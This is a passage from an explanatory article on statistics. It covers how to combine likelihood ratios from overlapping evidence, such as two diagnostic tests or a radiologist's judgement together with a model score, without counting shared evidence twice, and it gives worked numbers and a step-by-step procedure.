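Someone with two positive test results has two separate reasons to think they are ill. Multiplying the tests' likelihood ratios is correct here because it counts both reasons, whereas averaging treats them as one. If the second test merely copied the first, multiplying would count the same evidence twice, and the average would be correct.

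For equally good normal scores, averaging the log likelihood ratios is correct when r = 1, and adding them is correct when r = 0. Most real pairs fall between the two. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend recalibrating the average on labelled cases. This can correct the average's scale, but it can't distinguish cases with the same average, such as one scored 50% and 50% and another scored 90% and 10%.

### Adding an expert who saw the same data

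An expert's judgement and a model's score often rely on some of the same facts. Suppose a radiologist and a model both use an X-ray with a likelihood ratio of 8. The radiologist also uses a physical examination with a ratio of 3, and the model also uses a blood test with a ratio of 2. If both combine their evidence correctly, the radiologist's ratio is 24 and the model's is 16.

| Method | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from a 10% prior |
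|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two opinions | 24 × 16 = 384 | 98% |
| Count each fact once | 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 | 84% |

Multiplying the two opinions counts the X-ray twice. Dividing the product by 8 would fix this, but in practice nobody knows how much of an expert's opinion comes from each fact. (They might also misread the X-ray in the same way, or in different ways.)

The joint model above can also combine an expert's judgment with a model's score, using the expert's log-odds as one input and the model's as the other. Fitting it requires past cases in which the expert wrote down a probability before seeing the score. If the expert has already seen the score, their probability includes it, and multiplying their odds by the score's likelihood ratio would count the score twice. The fitted weights apply only to that expert or group, because another expert may rely on different information or be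 more overconfident.

Without such records, the expert usually does better to review the facts one by one than to merge two overall opinions. The radiologist could start from the model's 16 and add only the physical examination, which the model didn't have. This gives 16 × 3 = 48, the correct ratio.

### A procedure for combining evidence

1. Choose the prior and the predictor before looking at any results. Write down what information the prior already includes, such as a family history or the rarity of a variant.
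2. List what each piece of evidence draws on, including the training data and labels behind any model. Put pieces that share a source or are likely to fail in the same cases into one group.
3. Convert each piece into a likelihood ratio for the population in question, using a cautious bound if the estimate is uncertain.
4. If there are a few hundred labelled cases with all the evidence recorded, fit a joint model. Check its calibration on new cases, especially at the highest probabilities, where double counting does most damage.
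5. If there are too few labels for that, estimate the correlation separately among positives and negatives. For two roughly equal scores with a similar correlation r in both classes, divide the summed log ratios by 1 + r.
6. If there are no labels, keep one preselected piece from each group and multiply only between groups. When nearly all the unlabelled cases are negative, their correlations give a rough idea of how often two scores share false alarms.

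In the last case, it also helps to check whether the decision depends on independence. Suppose earlier studies give a predictor a likelihood ratio of 10 and an assay a ratio of 8. Their combined ratio is about 10 if they overlap completely and 80 if they are independent. With a 10% prior, the probability is then 53% or 90%, though shared false alarms could push it below 53%. Someone who would act at 30% can go ahead, but someone who needs 80% needs evidence of a different kind, such as whether the variant occurs in affected relatives.
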